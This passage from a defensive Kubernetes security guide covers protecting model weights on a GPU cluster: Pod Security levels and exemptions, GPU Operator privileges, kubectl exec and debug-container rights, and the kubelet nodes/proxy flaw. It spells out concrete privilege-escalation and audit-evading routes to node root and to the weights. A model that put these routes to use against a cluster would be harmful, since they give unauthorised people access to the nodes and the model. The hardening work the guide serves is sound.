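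| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Memory, in most cases | There are known routes to root on the node |
| Privileged without hostPID | Files directly, memory after one more step | It can open disks and load kernel modules |
| Privileged and hostPID | Memory | It passes both parts of the kernel's rule |
| Read-only hostPath to /proc | Same as hostPID | The mount shows the node's processes |
| Read-only hostPath to /var/lib/kubelet | Files | Includes Secrets and memory-backed volumes |
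| Writable hostPath to /, or any mount of the runtime socket | Memory after one more step | It can start a root process on the node |
| hostIPC | Neither, unless the server also uses hostIPC | Only shared segments are exposed |
| shareProcessNamespace | Neither | It covers only the pod's own containers |

### The three Pod Security Standards

Few teams could check every manifest against such a table by hand. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels that cover most of its settings. The Privileged level has no restrictions. Baseline blocks known ways to escalate privileges but accepts a pod with default settings. Restricted also enforces current good practices for hardening pods, which somewhat reduces compatibility.

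| Setting | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged, hostPID, hostIPC, hostNetwork | Rejects | Rejects |
| hostPath in the manifest | Rejects | Rejects |
| Added capabilities | Allows 13 common ones | Allows only NET_BIND_SERVICE, and the container must drop all others |
| Seccomp | Rejects "Unconfined" but accepts no setting | Requires a profile |
| AppArmor turned off | Rejects | Rejects |
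| Running as root | Accepts | Rejects |
| shareProcessNamespace | Accepts | Accepts |
| A storage claim backed by a hostPath volume | Accepts | Accepts |

The Baseline policy blocks every combination in the earlier table that reaches the model server's memory from another pod, except those that use a storage claim. The 13 capabilities it allows don't include the tracing, system-administration or BPF capabilities. They also don't include CAP_IPC_LOCK, so a server that needs it for fast networking can't run in a namespace that enforces Baseline.

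An ordinary model server gets its GPUs from the device plugin, a program that advertises them to the kubelet, and doesn't need to be privileged. It can usually meet Restricted if its image runs as a non-root user. That is worth the work, but holding neighbouring pods to at least Baseline does more to protect the server from them.

Neither level controls which GPUs a container can open. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the GPU Operator, which manages GPUs on Kubernetes, describe "GPU management containers", such as monitoring agents, that get access to all GPUs on a node through an environment variable and a particular runtime class. An ordinary pod could use the same settings. This bypasses the scheduler's allocation, but it shouldn't expose the weights by itself because the GPU driver keeps the memory of different processes separate. A separate admission rule can reject the variable and the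 runtime class outside the namespaces that need them.

### Namespace labels and exemptions

The admission check built into Kubernetes applies a standard to each namespace according to its labels. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three modes: "enforce" rejects a pod that breaks the standard, "audit" records the violation in the audit log, and "warn" shows the user a message. A namespace labelled only with "warn: restricted" looks protected in a quick review but accepts privileged pods. A namespace without labels also accepts them, unless the cluster's operator has set a stricter default.

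The "enforce" mode applies to pods, not to the Deployments that create them. If a developer submits a Deployment with a privileged template, the API server accepts the Deployment and then rejects its pods. Stricter labels also don't stop pods that are already running, so the reviewer should check live pods as well as labels. A label can pin the standard to one Kubernetes version, which keeps upgrades from unexpectedly changing the rules, but later additions to the standard then have no effect until someone updates the label.

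Exemptions skip all three modes. An operator can exempt usernames, runtime classes or namespaces in a configuration file on the control plane, so someone who checks only namespace labels won't see the exemptions. Alauda, which makes a Kubernetes platform, includes a sample configuration in *Pod Security Admission* that exempts the user "admin" and the runtime class "nvidia". With that configuration, a developer in the "inference" namespace could create a privileged pod despite a Restricted label by adding one line to a manifest to name the "nvidia" runtime class. The runtime class exemption is mostly unnecessary because ordinary GPU workloads have not had to name this class since version 25.10.0 of the GPU Operator.

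A username exemption can be just as broad. Controllers create most pods on users' behalf, so exempting a controller's service account implicitly exempts anyone who can create the corresponding workload, as the Kubernetes documentation warns. Exempting a user also exempts anyone allowed to impersonate that user.

Exempt namespaces are common because storage, network and monitoring software often needs access to the node. SUSE's *Sample PodSecurityConfiguration* enforces Restricted by default on clusters managed with the company's Rancher software, but exempts a long list of namespaces. Anyone who can create pods in one of them can become root on a node, so the inventory of rights should include each of them alongside "inference". If a listed namespace doesn't exist on the cluster, someone who can create namespaces could create it and use the exemption, so operators should delete the entries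 they don't need.

To test the result, an engineer can submit a privileged pod to each namespace as a server-side dry run, which applies the API server's admission checks without creating anything. She should repeat the test under a developer's identity and with each runtime class in the cluster. The API server also counts exempt requests in the metric pod_security_exemptions_total, which shows whether anyone is using the exemptions.

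### User namespaces and GPUs

A container that runs as root is also root on the node unless it has its own user namespace. The pod setting "hostUsers: false" provides one. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* explains that the kubelet then gives each pod a range of user IDs on the node that doesn't overlap with any other pod's. Two pods that both run as user 1000 therefore have different user IDs on the node, and capabilities granted to a pod don't apply outside it. A pod with CAP_SYS_PTRACE could trace its own processes but not the model server's.

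The feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.36 in April 2026. It is available by default, but Kubernetes uses it only for pods whose settings enable it. In practice, it needs Linux 6.3 or later and, if the runtime is containerd, containerd 2.0 or later. Kubernetes (2025) demonstrated that it mitigates CVE-2024-21626 and CVE-2022-0492, two known flaws that could let a container reach the node.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list "hostUsers: false" as unsupported for pods that request GPUs and for pods that the GPU Operator manages, which is a serious obstacle for model servers. The helper program that prepares the GPU for the container runs as the remapped user, so it can't read the container's configuration and container creation fails. NVIDIA listed this problem under version 26.3.1, and the notes up to 26.7.0 mention no fix. Newer versions exist, so an operator should test the one installed. Servers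 that read weights from NFS, a common network file system, can't use the setting either.

For now, user namespaces are most useful for the other pods on a GPU node, such as log collectors and web services. Kubernetes doesn't allow them together with hostPID or hostIPC. By default, it also rejects them with hostNetwork, although Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* proposes to allow that combination. User namespaces give little protection against hostPath, because Kubernetes maps file ownership so that root in the container can still read root's files on a mounted volume.

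When GPU support arrives, giving the model server its own user namespace may let some other pods trace it without CAP_SYS_PTRACE. The kernel gives the user who created a namespace all capabilities inside it, and container runtimes normally create the namespace as the node's root user. A pod with hostPID that runs as root without its own user namespace could therefore trace the server. An engineer should test this before relying on the setting, and should keep hostPID off the node's other pods regardless of the result.

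The setting also changes admission checks. A pod with its own user namespace may run as root even in a Restricted namespace, because its root user has no privileges on the node. A custom rule that rejects all root containers would block such pods for little benefit.

### Which GPU-support pods need access to the node

Baseline would reject some of the software that makes GPUs usable. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* lists the main components that the GPU Operator places on an ordinary GPU node. The following table covers all of them except two that only detect and label hardware.

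| Component | Purpose | Access to the node |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Loads the GPU driver into the kernel | Privileged, hostPID, hostIPC |
| Container toolkit | Sets up the container runtime for GPUs | Privileged, hostPID, hostIPC |
| MIG Manager | Divides a GPU into smaller ones | Copies a program to the node and runs it there |
| Device plugin | Advertises GPUs to the kubelet | All GPUs, and a hostPath mount of the kubelet's plugin directory |
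| DCGM and DCGM Exporter | Measure GPU use and health | All GPUs |

NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* lists these settings for two of the "several" components that need them, the driver and the container toolkit. They need the settings for tasks such as loading kernel modules, restarting containerd and accessing the node's files and devices. These tasks amount to administering the node, so no tighter pod setting would make either component harmless.

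Monitoring offers more room to reduce privileges. The user notes on a running installation in lasy's *NVIDIA GPU Operator* record that both the device plugin and DCGM Exporter ran as root and held a GPU device open. Operators often also give DCGM Exporter CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which it needs for detailed profiling measurements but probably not for temperature and utilisation figures. Another option adds pod labels to the measurements and lets the exporter's service account read every pod object in the cluster. This doesn't expose memory, but pod objects can contain keys that developers wrote directly into environment variables.

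Fast networking can add more privileged pods. *nvidia-peermem* is a kernel module that lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly. The manifest *configs/nvidia-peermem-reloader/ds.yaml* defines a privileged DaemonSet that mainly loads this module. It mounts /lib/modules read-only, which makes little difference because the container is already privileged. The GPU Operator can load the same module through its driver pods, so clusters that use the Operator may not need the extra DaemonSet.

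### Isolating the 60 privileged pods

If the three GPU-support DaemonSets in the example are the driver, the container toolkit and the device plugin, the best improvement is to reduce the number of privileged pods they run, currently 60. According to NVIDIA, the Operator can skip the driver container on nodes where the driver is already installed, and it has a similar option for the toolkit. Building both into the company's node image would remove 40 of the 60 pods. The people who build the image would gain little new power, because they already control the node's kernel. However, each driver update would require a new image and a restart of all 20 nodes.

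The remaining 20 device-plugin pods, or all 60 if the company keeps them, need their own namespace. It will carry the Privileged label, so anyone who can create or change a pod there, or run commands in one, effectively has root access to every GPU node. NVIDIA advises giving only the cluster administrator access to the Operator's namespace. The monitoring DaemonSet and other teams' software should run in other namespaces, under the strictest standard they can meet.

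Rights outside the namespace matter too. The Operator reads its configuration, including the image repository and version of each component, from a cluster-wide object called ClusterPolicy. Someone who can edit that object can make the Operator start a different image as a privileged pod on every GPU node, even without the right to create pods. Newer installations may use NVIDIADriver and GPUCluster objects for the same purpose. RKE2's *GPU Operators*, a set of instructions for that Kubernetes distribution, puts the object that installs the Operator in the kube-system namespace. A reviewer's inventory should include the right to change any of these objects.

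The built-in admission check can't distinguish the expected pods from others in a Privileged namespace. Kubernetes offers no standard level between Privileged and Baseline because software that needs more than Baseline allows varies too much in its requirements. The operator can write a custom admission rule for the namespace that accepts only the three known DaemonSets, with their service accounts, host paths and images from an approved list.

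The company should copy the images to its own registry and refer to each by its digest, a hash of the contents. A version tag isn't enough, since someone with access to the registry can move the tag to a different image. The registry then needs the same protection as the namespace.

Published installation instructions don't always follow this practice. Google Cloud's *Manage the GPU Stack with the NVIDIA GPU Operator* has users apply a driver-installation DaemonSet from the master branch of a public code repository, so the cluster receives whatever version is there at the time. The *nvidia-peermem* manifest downloads a package from the internet each time its privileged container starts. RKE2's instructions are better in this respect because they name a fixed version of the Operator. An operator can save a reviewed copy of each manifest, build the downloaded packages into the image, and have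 a second person approve every change.

Updates should go first to the 4 GPU nodes that don't run a model server. An update can weaken isolation even if it contains no malicious code. Before version 26.3.3 of the GPU Operator, a fault in the device plugin gave GPU containers access to all of a node's high-speed network devices, not just the ones intended for them. An engineer could catch this kind of fault by comparing the devices visible in a test pod before and after the update. Malicious code might go unnoticed on the test nodes, so testing can't replace control over who approves the images.

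## Restricting kubectl exec and debug containers

Strict pod settings keep other pods away from the model server's process, but not a program that someone starts inside the server's own container. Engineers routinely start such programs with the "exec" command of kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line client, to look at a file or open a shell. The built-in edit role allows this command, so each of the 12 developers in the example can use it on all 16 model servers.

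### From the client to a new process

An exec request passes through four programs:

1. Kubectl sends the API server a request that names the pod, the container and the command, and asks to turn the connection into a two-way stream.
2. The API server authenticates the user, checks for the right to create pods/exec, and runs admission control, which treats the request as a "connect" operation.
3. The API server forwards the stream to the kubelet on the pod's node. The kubelet authenticates the API server and has no information about the user behind the request.
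4. The kubelet passes the command to the container runtime. The runtime starts a new process in the container's namespaces and cgroup and connects its input and output to the stream.

A `kubectl exec` session doesn't change the pod object, so a reviewer can't detect the session by reading the object later. The API server's audit log can record the user, the pod and the command that opened the session. If that command was a shell, the log doesn't record what the user typed into it.

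### What the new process inherits

The runtime gives a process started with `kubectl exec` nearly the same settings as the container's main process, and the command has no option for choosing a different user.

| Property | What the new process gets |
|---|---|
| User and groups | Those configured for the container, usually the model server's own |
| Capabilities and security profiles | Those configured for the container |
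| Mounts | The container's file system, with the weights volume, mounted Secrets and service-account token |
| Devices | The GPUs assigned to the container |
| Environment | The variables from the image and manifest, including a decryption key if the manifest puts one there |

A process started with `kubectl exec` in the inference server's container shares the server's process-ID namespace and normally has matching user IDs and capabilities. It therefore passes the kernel's credential check and can read and alter the server's memory unless another control prevents it. Setting Yama's `ptrace_scope` to 1 normally blocks this access, because the new process is a child of the container runtime and not an ancestor of the server.

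Some images start as root and then switch the server to an ordinary user. In those containers, a process started with kubectl exec runs as root, so its user ID doesn't match the server's. This mismatch is a weak barrier, because the default capabilities let root in a container switch to the server's user ID and then pass the check.

Blocking memory reads protects little, because a process started with kubectl exec has the same weight files and the same key or token that the server had at start-up, so it can decrypt the model. An operator can make this harder by configuring the key service to release the key only once per pod. But if the server loads plug-ins or cached code from a writable volume, the exec user can change those files, and the server will run the changed code after its next restart.

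### Attach, port-forward and cp

Three other kubectl commands open a stream to a running pod in a similar way:

| Command | Right it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| exec | pods/exec | Starts a new process in a container |
| cp | pods/exec | Runs the archive program tar in the container and transfers files through it |
| attach | pods/attach | Connects to the input and output of a container's main process |
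| port-forward | pods/portforward | Opens a connection to a network port inside the pod |

Removing exec access also disables `kubectl cp`. Leaving tar out of the image makes `kubectl cp` fail, but a user with exec access can still copy out a file using any program that can print it.

Attaching to a model server usually shows no more than its logs do, because few model servers read from standard input. Attaching is more dangerous when the pod contains a debug container with an open shell. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-277* (2019), the proposal that introduced debug containers, some runtimes let several clients attach to the same container and share its terminal. The shell also keeps running if the engineer's connection drops, so someone with only the attach right could take over the session.

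Port-forward reaches ports that accept connections only from inside the pod, and network policies usually don't filter it. Developers sometimes put a profiler or an administration interface on such a port because it seems private. If that interface can run code or load a different model file, port-forward is as powerful as exec. The edit role also includes pods/proxy, which relays web requests to a pod through the API server, so a custom role should leave out both port-forward and pods/proxy.

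### The create check on WebSocket requests

Before Kubernetes 1.35, a user with only the "get" verb on pods/exec could run commands in a pod. Older clients open the stream with an HTTP POST request, which Kubernetes maps to "create". The newer WebSocket protocol must open with a GET request, which maps to "get". A role intended to be read-only, with "get" on every resource, therefore also allowed exec. Red Hat's *Add additional authorization to WebSocket stream*, a feature request for OpenShift, describes this as expected behaviour but notes that it may confuse customers, who would expect exec to require "create".

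The API server now checks for "create" as well as "get" on WebSocket requests to exec, attach and port-forward, so a role for current clients should include both verbs. The Kubernetes list of feature gates (switches for individual features) shows the "create" check as beta and on by default since version 1.35, which Kubernetes (2025) announced on 17 December.

An administrator can turn the new check off to support older tools, so a reviewer should look for AuthorizePodWebsocketUpgradeCreatePermission in the API server's settings, or test with an account that has only "get" on pods/exec. On clusters older than 1.35, the reviewer should assume that anyone with "get" on pods/exec can run commands. The new check doesn't apply to requests that reach the kubelet directly, so "get" on nodes/proxy still allows exec on any version.

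### Ephemeral containers

Exec can start only programs that the container can already reach. Many teams build "distroless" images, which contain the application and its libraries but no shell or debugging tools. These images do little to stop exec on a typical model server, because a server written in Python needs a Python interpreter, which exec can start instead of a shell.

Kubernetes also offers a way round the missing tools. An ephemeral container is an extra container that a user adds to a running pod, from any image that admission control allows. Kubectl's "debug" command creates one in these steps, which KEP-277 sets out:

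1. The client fetches the pod object, adds the new container to its list of ephemeral containers, and sends the result to a separate address, pods/ephemeralcontainers.
2. The API server discards every other change to the pod and passes the whole pod object to admission control.
3. The kubelet notices the change and starts the container next to the existing ones, without restarting them.
4. The client attaches to the new container's terminal.

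To add a debug container, a user needs the "patch" verb on pods/ephemeralcontainers, and usually "update" too. Kubernetes' *Ephemeral Containers* explains that the built-in admin and edit roles omit this right so that administrators decide explicitly who gets it. The default namespace administrator role on the UK Ministry of Justice's shared platform also omits it, according to the ministry's *Ephemeral Containers*. The right is still a risk without exec and attach permissions, since a debug container can run a script and write the results to its log.

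A new debug container shares the pod's network but has its own file system and, by default, its own list of processes. If the request names a target container, the runtime places the debug container in the target's process-ID namespace, where the model server's process is visible. The kernel's credential check determines whether the debug container can read the server's memory and reach its files through /proc. The debug container can't request a GPU, because Kubernetes doesn't allow resource requests for ephemeral containers, but someone who can control the server's process can use its GPU.

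A debug container can also mount the pod's existing volumes if the request lists them. If it mounts the weights volume and the Secret that holds the key, someone using the container can get the weights without reading memory.

An ephemeral container stays in its pod until the pod is deleted, so a reviewer can list the debug containers of every running pod and ask the owners to explain them. An engineer who wants to remove one has to delete the pod, and the replacement has to load 140 GB of weights again. Kubernetes doesn't reserve memory for debug containers, so a tool that uses a lot of memory can push the pod over its limits and get it evicted.

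### What the debugging profiles add

Kubectl has profiles that set a debug container's security settings. The table follows Kubernetes' *KEP-1441* (2019), the proposal for `kubectl debug`, and adds each profile's result in a namespace that enforces the Baseline standard.

| Profile | Settings for a debug container in a running pod | Under Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| general | Adds the tracing capability, CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Rejected |
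| baseline | Adds nothing | Accepted |
| restricted | Requires a non-root user and drops all capabilities | Accepted |
| netadmin | Adds CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_NET_RAW | Rejected |
| sysadmin | Makes the container privileged | Rejected |

The general profile became the default in kubectl 1.36, so after an upgrade, the same debug command requests a container that can read the server's memory unless Yama is set to 3. Kubernetes' *Debug Running Pods* still gives the older "legacy" profile as the default, but the current reference page, *kubectl debug*, gives "general" as the default and no longer lists "legacy". The sysadmin profile gives access beyond the pod, because its privileged container amounts to root on the node.

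The baseline and restricted profiles protect the server only where Yama is set to 1 or higher. With Yama off, a debug container with the same user ID as the server passes the credential check without any added capability. An engineer can use a custom profile, a file of settings that overrides the built-in ones, to choose the user ID and to add volume mounts and environment variables.

Some apparent controls, such as running a pod as a non-root user, only slow an engineer down. According to ManKier's copy of the *kubectl-debug* manual page, a profile's capabilities may not work if the whole pod runs as a non-root user, because Linux doesn't normally activate added capabilities for such a user. In *K8s* (2024), tom1299 describes a pod whose non-root rule stopped a debug image from starting even with the sysadmin profile, then changes the setting with a custom profile.

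Debug profiles exist only in kubectl, and the API server receives the resulting container settings. A user can write those settings by hand, so telling developers to use the restricted profile doesn't prevent them from requesting more privileges.

### Debugging a copy of the pod

Kubectl can also copy a pod and debug the copy. This requires permission to create pods, not to add ephemeral containers, so the 12 developers can do it with the edit role alone. The copy has the same volumes, Secrets and service account as the original, and the developer can add a container, replace the image or change the command. By default, all containers in the copy can see each other's processes.

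The copy doesn't contain the original's memory. If it runs the model server, it needs a free GPU and loads the weights again, so its host memory may hold most of the model during loading. If the developer replaces the server's command with a shell, the copy doesn't load the model but still has everything needed to decrypt it.

Kubectl removes the original pod's labels from the copy so that the copy receives no user traffic. Network policies often select pods by label, so a rule limiting where the model server can send data may not apply to its copy. A policy that covers every pod in the "inference" namespace avoids this gap.

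For ordinary faults, a copy of the server running a test model in a separate namespace gives engineers most of what they need without exposing the weights. The copy starts in a clean state, so it doesn't help with faults that build up over days, such as a memory leak or a hung GPU operation, and those are the faults that justify access to the live server.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it stops | Cost to the on-call engineer | Who can bypass it |
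|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the rights | Exec, attach, port-forward and debug containers for that user | Must work from logs and metrics or call someone else | Anyone who can grant the rights back or impersonate a holder |
| Admission rules for exec and debug containers | Sessions in chosen namespaces, or unapproved images and settings | Can use only approved tools, and a faulty rule blocks every session | Anyone who can edit the rule |
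| Pod Security | Privileged debug containers and most added capabilities | Debuggers that need the tracing capability fail | Anyone who can change the namespace's labels or use an exemption |
| Time-limited access with a second approver | Permanent access, and access by one person alone | Waits for an approver, perhaps at night | Anyone who can approve their own request or grant the right directly |

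Removing a user's rights to use kubectl exec and debug containers gives the most protection for the least work, but only if the user also loses the right to create and change workloads, because that right alone provides a path to the weights.

An admission rule for exec can check the user, the namespace, the container and the opening command. It can't check what the user later types into a shell, so a rule meant to allow only harmless commands must not allow a shell or an interpreter. Debug containers need their own rule, because a rule that covers only "pods" doesn't match requests to pods/ephemeralcontainers. The first version of the feature didn't allow security settings on debug containers, and some admission software ignored those settings. KEP-277 warns that such software is "at risk of no longer protecting against privilege escalation". An operator should test the installed admission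 software by requesting a privileged debug container.

Pod Security applies the same limits to debug containers as to ordinary ones, but it has no rules for exec. Even its Restricted level allows a debug container that mounts the key and the weights. Pod Security does keep a debugging session from turning into root access to the node.

A RoleBinding has no expiry date, so time-limited access requires either a separate tool that deletes the binding or an identity provider that ends the user's group membership. The API server checks permissions only when a session opens, so an open shell keeps working after access is revoked. The tool therefore has to end the session too, most reliably by deleting the pod.

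Cluster administrators can bypass all four controls. Moving the admission rules into files on the control plane would not remove their right to use exec. Designs that keep administrators out need software inside the pod's own virtual machine to refuse exec requests.

### Replacing exec for the 12 developers

Moving the 12 developers from edit to view, as in the earlier inventory, also takes exec away from them and leaves them the logs. Before the switch, someone should ask what each developer used exec for in the past month. The most common uses probably have simple replacements:

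- For GPU use and temperature, the measurements from the monitoring DaemonSet.
- For log files inside the container, a server setting that writes them to standard output, where "kubectl logs" finds them.
- For the settings in use, a line that the server logs at start-up, without keys or tokens.
- For a hung server, a stack trace (a list of the functions each thread is running) that the server writes to its log when a request takes too long.

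Logs now reach all 12 developers, so the server must not write users' prompts or memory dumps to them.

For the remaining cases, the on-call developer requests an emergency role, naming one pod and giving a reason, and a second person approves the request. A small tool then creates a role with "get" and "create" on pods/exec for that pod only, binds it to the developer, and deletes the role and its binding after an hour. RBAC can limit exec by name because the pod already exists. If the Deployment replaces the pod, the new one has a different name, so the role doesn't give access to it.

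The role leaves out attach, port-forward and debug containers. If the image lacks a necessary tool, an administrator can add a debug container from an approved image. Security and support teams may ask for permanent permission to add debug containers themselves. KEP-1441 describes a security engineer who runs an audit container in every pod and a support engineer who runs a diagnostic script in customers' pods. In the "inference" namespace, either would give another team a permanent path to the weights.

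An hour is long enough to steal the model through exec, even if the network policy blocks all other routes. At 50 megabytes per second, copying 140 GB takes about 47 minutes. The approver should treat each request as access to the full weights, and an alert on the amount of data leaving through exec should end the session early. After the session, the tool deletes the pod, which removes any leftover processes and makes the API server reject the pod's service-account token. An outside key service that checks only the token's signature and expiry may still accept it. If the session exposed the decryption key, the company should also re-encrypt the stored weights with a new key.

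The tool's service account also has a path to the weights, because it needs either the exec right or the "escalate" verb to write the emergency role. Two administrators and the deployment account remain after the earlier reductions, so four identities normally have a path to the weights, and five do during an approved session.

### Refusals to expect in a test

The reviewer can test the result against one model server, using a harmless command for each exec attempt. If she impersonates a developer, she must specify the developer's groups as well as the username. Otherwise, the API server won't apply rights granted through those groups, and it may refuse a request that it would allow from the real developer.

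| Identity and action | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Developer reads the server's logs | Allowed |
| Developer uses exec or cp | RBAC refuses access to pods/exec |
| Account with only "get" on pods/exec uses exec over WebSocket | RBAC refuses "create" on pods/exec |
| Developer uses attach or port-forward | RBAC refuses access to pods/attach or pods/portforward |
| Developer adds a debug container | RBAC refuses "patch" on pods/ephemeralcontainers |
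| Developer makes a debugging copy of the pod | RBAC refuses "create" on pods |
| Developer changes the Deployment's image | RBAC refuses "patch" or "update" on deployments |
| Developer approves her own emergency request | The approval tool refuses |
| Developer with an approved request uses exec on the named pod | Allowed |
| The same developer uses exec on another model server | RBAC refuses access to pods/exec |
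| The same developer opens a session after the hour | RBAC refuses access to pods/exec, and the old session has ended |
| Administrator adds a debug container with the general or sysadmin profile | Pod Security refuses |

When a request fails, the reviewer needs to know why. An RBAC error gives the user, the verb and the resource, while a Pod Security error gives the standard and the setting that violates it. Kubernetes' guide to debugging pods shows a different error, in which exec fails because the container has no shell. The container runtime returns that error after the API server has accepted the request, so a reviewer who sees it knows that the developer can still run commands in the model server.

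## Closing the kubelet's direct interface

All the controls on exec described so far depend on the API server. The kubelet on each node also accepts HTTPS requests on its own port, normally 10250. An account with the wrong permission can use this interface to run commands in a model server without having pods/exec permission, getting a request approved or leaving an audit log entry that shows the command.

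### Two routes to the same kubelet

The API server needs the interface to forward exec sessions and fetch container logs. Monitoring agents use it to read metrics and list the pods on a node. The same port serves the kubelet's configuration and can be used to save a container's memory to disk.

A client can send a request to the kubelet through the API server or connect directly to the kubelet's port on the node. According to Elastic's detection rule *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet*, going through the API server requires neither network access to the node nor the kubelet's certificates.

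| | Through the API server's node proxy | Directly to the kubelet |
|---|---|---|
| Right needed | nodes/proxy for every path | Depends on the path |
| Admission control | Applies | Does not apply |
| Audit log | Records the caller and the full address of the request | Records only an authorization check |
| Network access needed | To the API server | To port 10250 on the node |

When the kubelet receives a direct request, it sends the API server a SubjectAccessReview query to check whether the caller has the necessary right. The audit log records this query. In an example Helton published, the entry lists the kubelet's node identity as the user and doesn't name the caller. An operator can log these queries at the more detailed "Request" level, which adds the caller, the verb and the node. Even then, the log doesn't show which pod the caller reached or what command it ran, because the query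 doesn't contain that information. Repeated requests may leave no entry, because the kubelet caches each positive answer (for five minutes by default).

The kubelet makes this check only if configured to. According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*, a kubelet without such settings accepts anonymous requests and allows all of them. Most providers change these defaults, according to Kubernetes' guidance on bypassing the API server. On a standard AKS cluster, for example, the port listens on all network interfaces but requires authentication for most paths, according to Datadog Security Labs' *kubernetes security fundamentals part 2*. A reviewer should confirm on every node that anonymous access is off, that the authorization mode is "Webhook", and that the older read-only port, 10255, is closed. If a node has the wrong mode, RBAC changes won't protect the model server on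 it.

### How a "get" right allowed command execution

Monitoring agents used to read pod lists and health information from port 10255, which required no credentials. Kubernetes later turned that port off by default, so the agents moved to port 10250. Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024) explains that listing pods there required the nodes/proxy permission, which also allows running commands. Administrators usually granted it with only the "get" verb, which looked read-only.

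In January 2026, Helton showed that "get" on nodes/proxy is enough to run commands in any pod on any node whose kubelet the account can reach. He tested Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35. The cause is the way the kubelet works out which right to check:

1. It derives the verb from the HTTP method, so a WebSocket connection, which opens with a GET request, counts as "get" even if it will carry a command.
2. It derives the resource from the path. The path for running commands has no right of its own, so the kubelet uses the general one, nodes/proxy.
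3. It checks whether the caller may "get" nodes/proxy, opens the connection and starts the command. It makes no second check for "create".

When Helton sent the same request as an ordinary POST, the kubelet refused it because his account lacked "create".

A command started this way in a model server's container has the same access to the weights as one started with `kubectl exec`. The traffic bypasses the API server, so admission rules for exec don't apply, and an alert there on data leaving through exec sessions won't fire. The caller can also run a command in a privileged pod on the same node and become root on the node. Every GPU node in the example cluster has at least one such pod, so "get" on nodes/proxy is equivalent to root on all 20 nodes.

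Helton found 69 Helm charts (packages for installing software on Kubernetes) that mention the right, including charts for Prometheus, Grafana, Datadog and Elastic. The number of affected products is smaller, because eight of the charts are variants of one product, vCluster. Some charts grant the right only when an optional feature is on. The list dates from January and can't include a company's in-house charts, so a reviewer should still search the cluster.

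### The maintainers' reply

Helton reported the behaviour to the Kubernetes Security Team on 1 November 2025. On 23 January, the team replied that it was "working as intended" and would not receive a CVE number. The team wrote that a fix would need special handling of the exec path in both the kubelet and the API server, so that each checked for "get" and "create", and called this approach "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". It prefers to give monitoring agents narrower rights, so that they no longer need nodes/proxy, and to consider retiring the old arrangement later.

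Helton disagrees. Kubernetes 1.35 had already corrected the same mismatch for pods/exec in the API server, and the kubelet's code already treats several paths separately. He argues that the narrower rights don't fix the fault, because anyone who still has "get" on nodes/proxy can run commands. A separate right for exec wouldn't be enough either, because "get" on that right would also allow someone to run commands.

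The maintainers reasonably argue that nodes/proxy was always too broad for a monitoring agent. But a second check in the kubelet would have protected clusters as their operators upgraded, without anyone editing a role. Their approach protects only clusters whose operators find and replace the old grants. Kubernetes now warns in its documentation that "get" on nodes/proxy is not a read-only permission.

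### Narrower rights since Kubernetes 1.36

Fine-grained kubelet authorization became generally available in Kubernetes 1.36, in April 2026. It had been on by default since version 1.33, although Helton writes that operators must turn it on. The following table shows which right the kubelet checks for each of the main paths when a client connects to it directly.

| Path | Right | What it gives access to |
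|---|---|---|
| /metrics | nodes/metrics | Measurements |
| /stats | nodes/stats | Resource use on the node |
| /logs | nodes/log | The node's log files |
| /pods and /runningPods | nodes/pods, otherwise nodes/proxy | Pod definitions, including environment variables written in them |
| /healthz | nodes/healthz, otherwise nodes/proxy | The kubelet's health |
| /configz | nodes/configz, otherwise nodes/proxy | The kubelet's configuration |
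| /checkpoint | nodes/checkpoint | Saving a container's memory to the node's disk |
| All others, including exec, run, attach, port-forward and container logs | nodes/proxy | Running commands in any container on the node |

Only nodes/pods, nodes/healthz and nodes/configz are new. For these, the kubelet checks the narrow right first, then nodes/proxy if the caller lacks it. Kubernetes added this fallback so that existing agents would keep working after an upgrade. The upgrade therefore leaves every existing nodes/proxy grant in place, and those grants still allow their holders to run commands.

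*KEP-2862* also explains that exec, run and attach still share one right because no case had been identified in which an attacker with one of them would gain anything from another. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't cover container logs, which are much less sensitive and still require nodes/proxy. A log collector that reads them through the kubelet should instead read the log files from a read-only mount of the node's log directory, or use the pods/log right through the API server.

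### Replacing the old grants

An engineer should start by finding the grants, because blocking the port first could cut off monitoring without removing anyone's rights. Nodes don't belong to a namespace, so only ClusterRoleBindings can grant nodes/proxy. She should search the ClusterRoles those bindings refer to for "nodes/proxy", "*/proxy" (the proxy right on every resource) and "*". She should also check who is bound to the built-in role system:kubelet-api-admin, which covers the whole interface. Normally, only the API server's own identity needs this role. The pods/proxy right in the edit role doesn't give access to the kubelet.

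She then replaces each grant with the rights that the agent needs. The kubelet doesn't provide a convenient list of the paths each agent uses, so the practical method is to change the role on a test cluster and see which requests fail. Two complications can make this harder:

- The narrow rights work only for direct connections. An agent that reads measurements through the API server needs nodes/proxy for every path, so someone has to reconfigure it to connect to port 10250 before removing the right.
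- A kubelet older than version 1.33 normally doesn't recognise nodes/pods, nodes/healthz or nodes/configz. An agent that has only these rights loses access to such a node. Granting both the old and the new rights during the upgrade avoids this, but the old one still allows command execution until someone removes it.

If an agent needs nodes/proxy, the role can limit the right to particular nodes by name. In the example cluster, it could name only the 4 GPU nodes that don't run a model server. This is awkward where nodes are added and removed automatically, because someone has to update the names. RBAC also can't limit each pod of a DaemonSet to its own node, since the pods normally share one service account. *KEP-2862* explicitly excluded such a restriction from its scope.

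After replacing the grants, the engineer restricts access to the port. *When “Read-Only” Isn’t* (Limanowski and Brown, 2026) recommends allowing only the API server and authorised monitoring systems to connect, and raising an alert when anything else tries. Their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells a test for this weakness, but the advice agrees with the Kubernetes project's own. A Kubernetes network policy may not be enough, because it generally can't block traffic between a pod and the node it runs on. It may also have no effect on pods that use the node's network. A firewall on the node can handle some of these cases, and the engineer should test the restriction from an ordinary pod on a GPU node.

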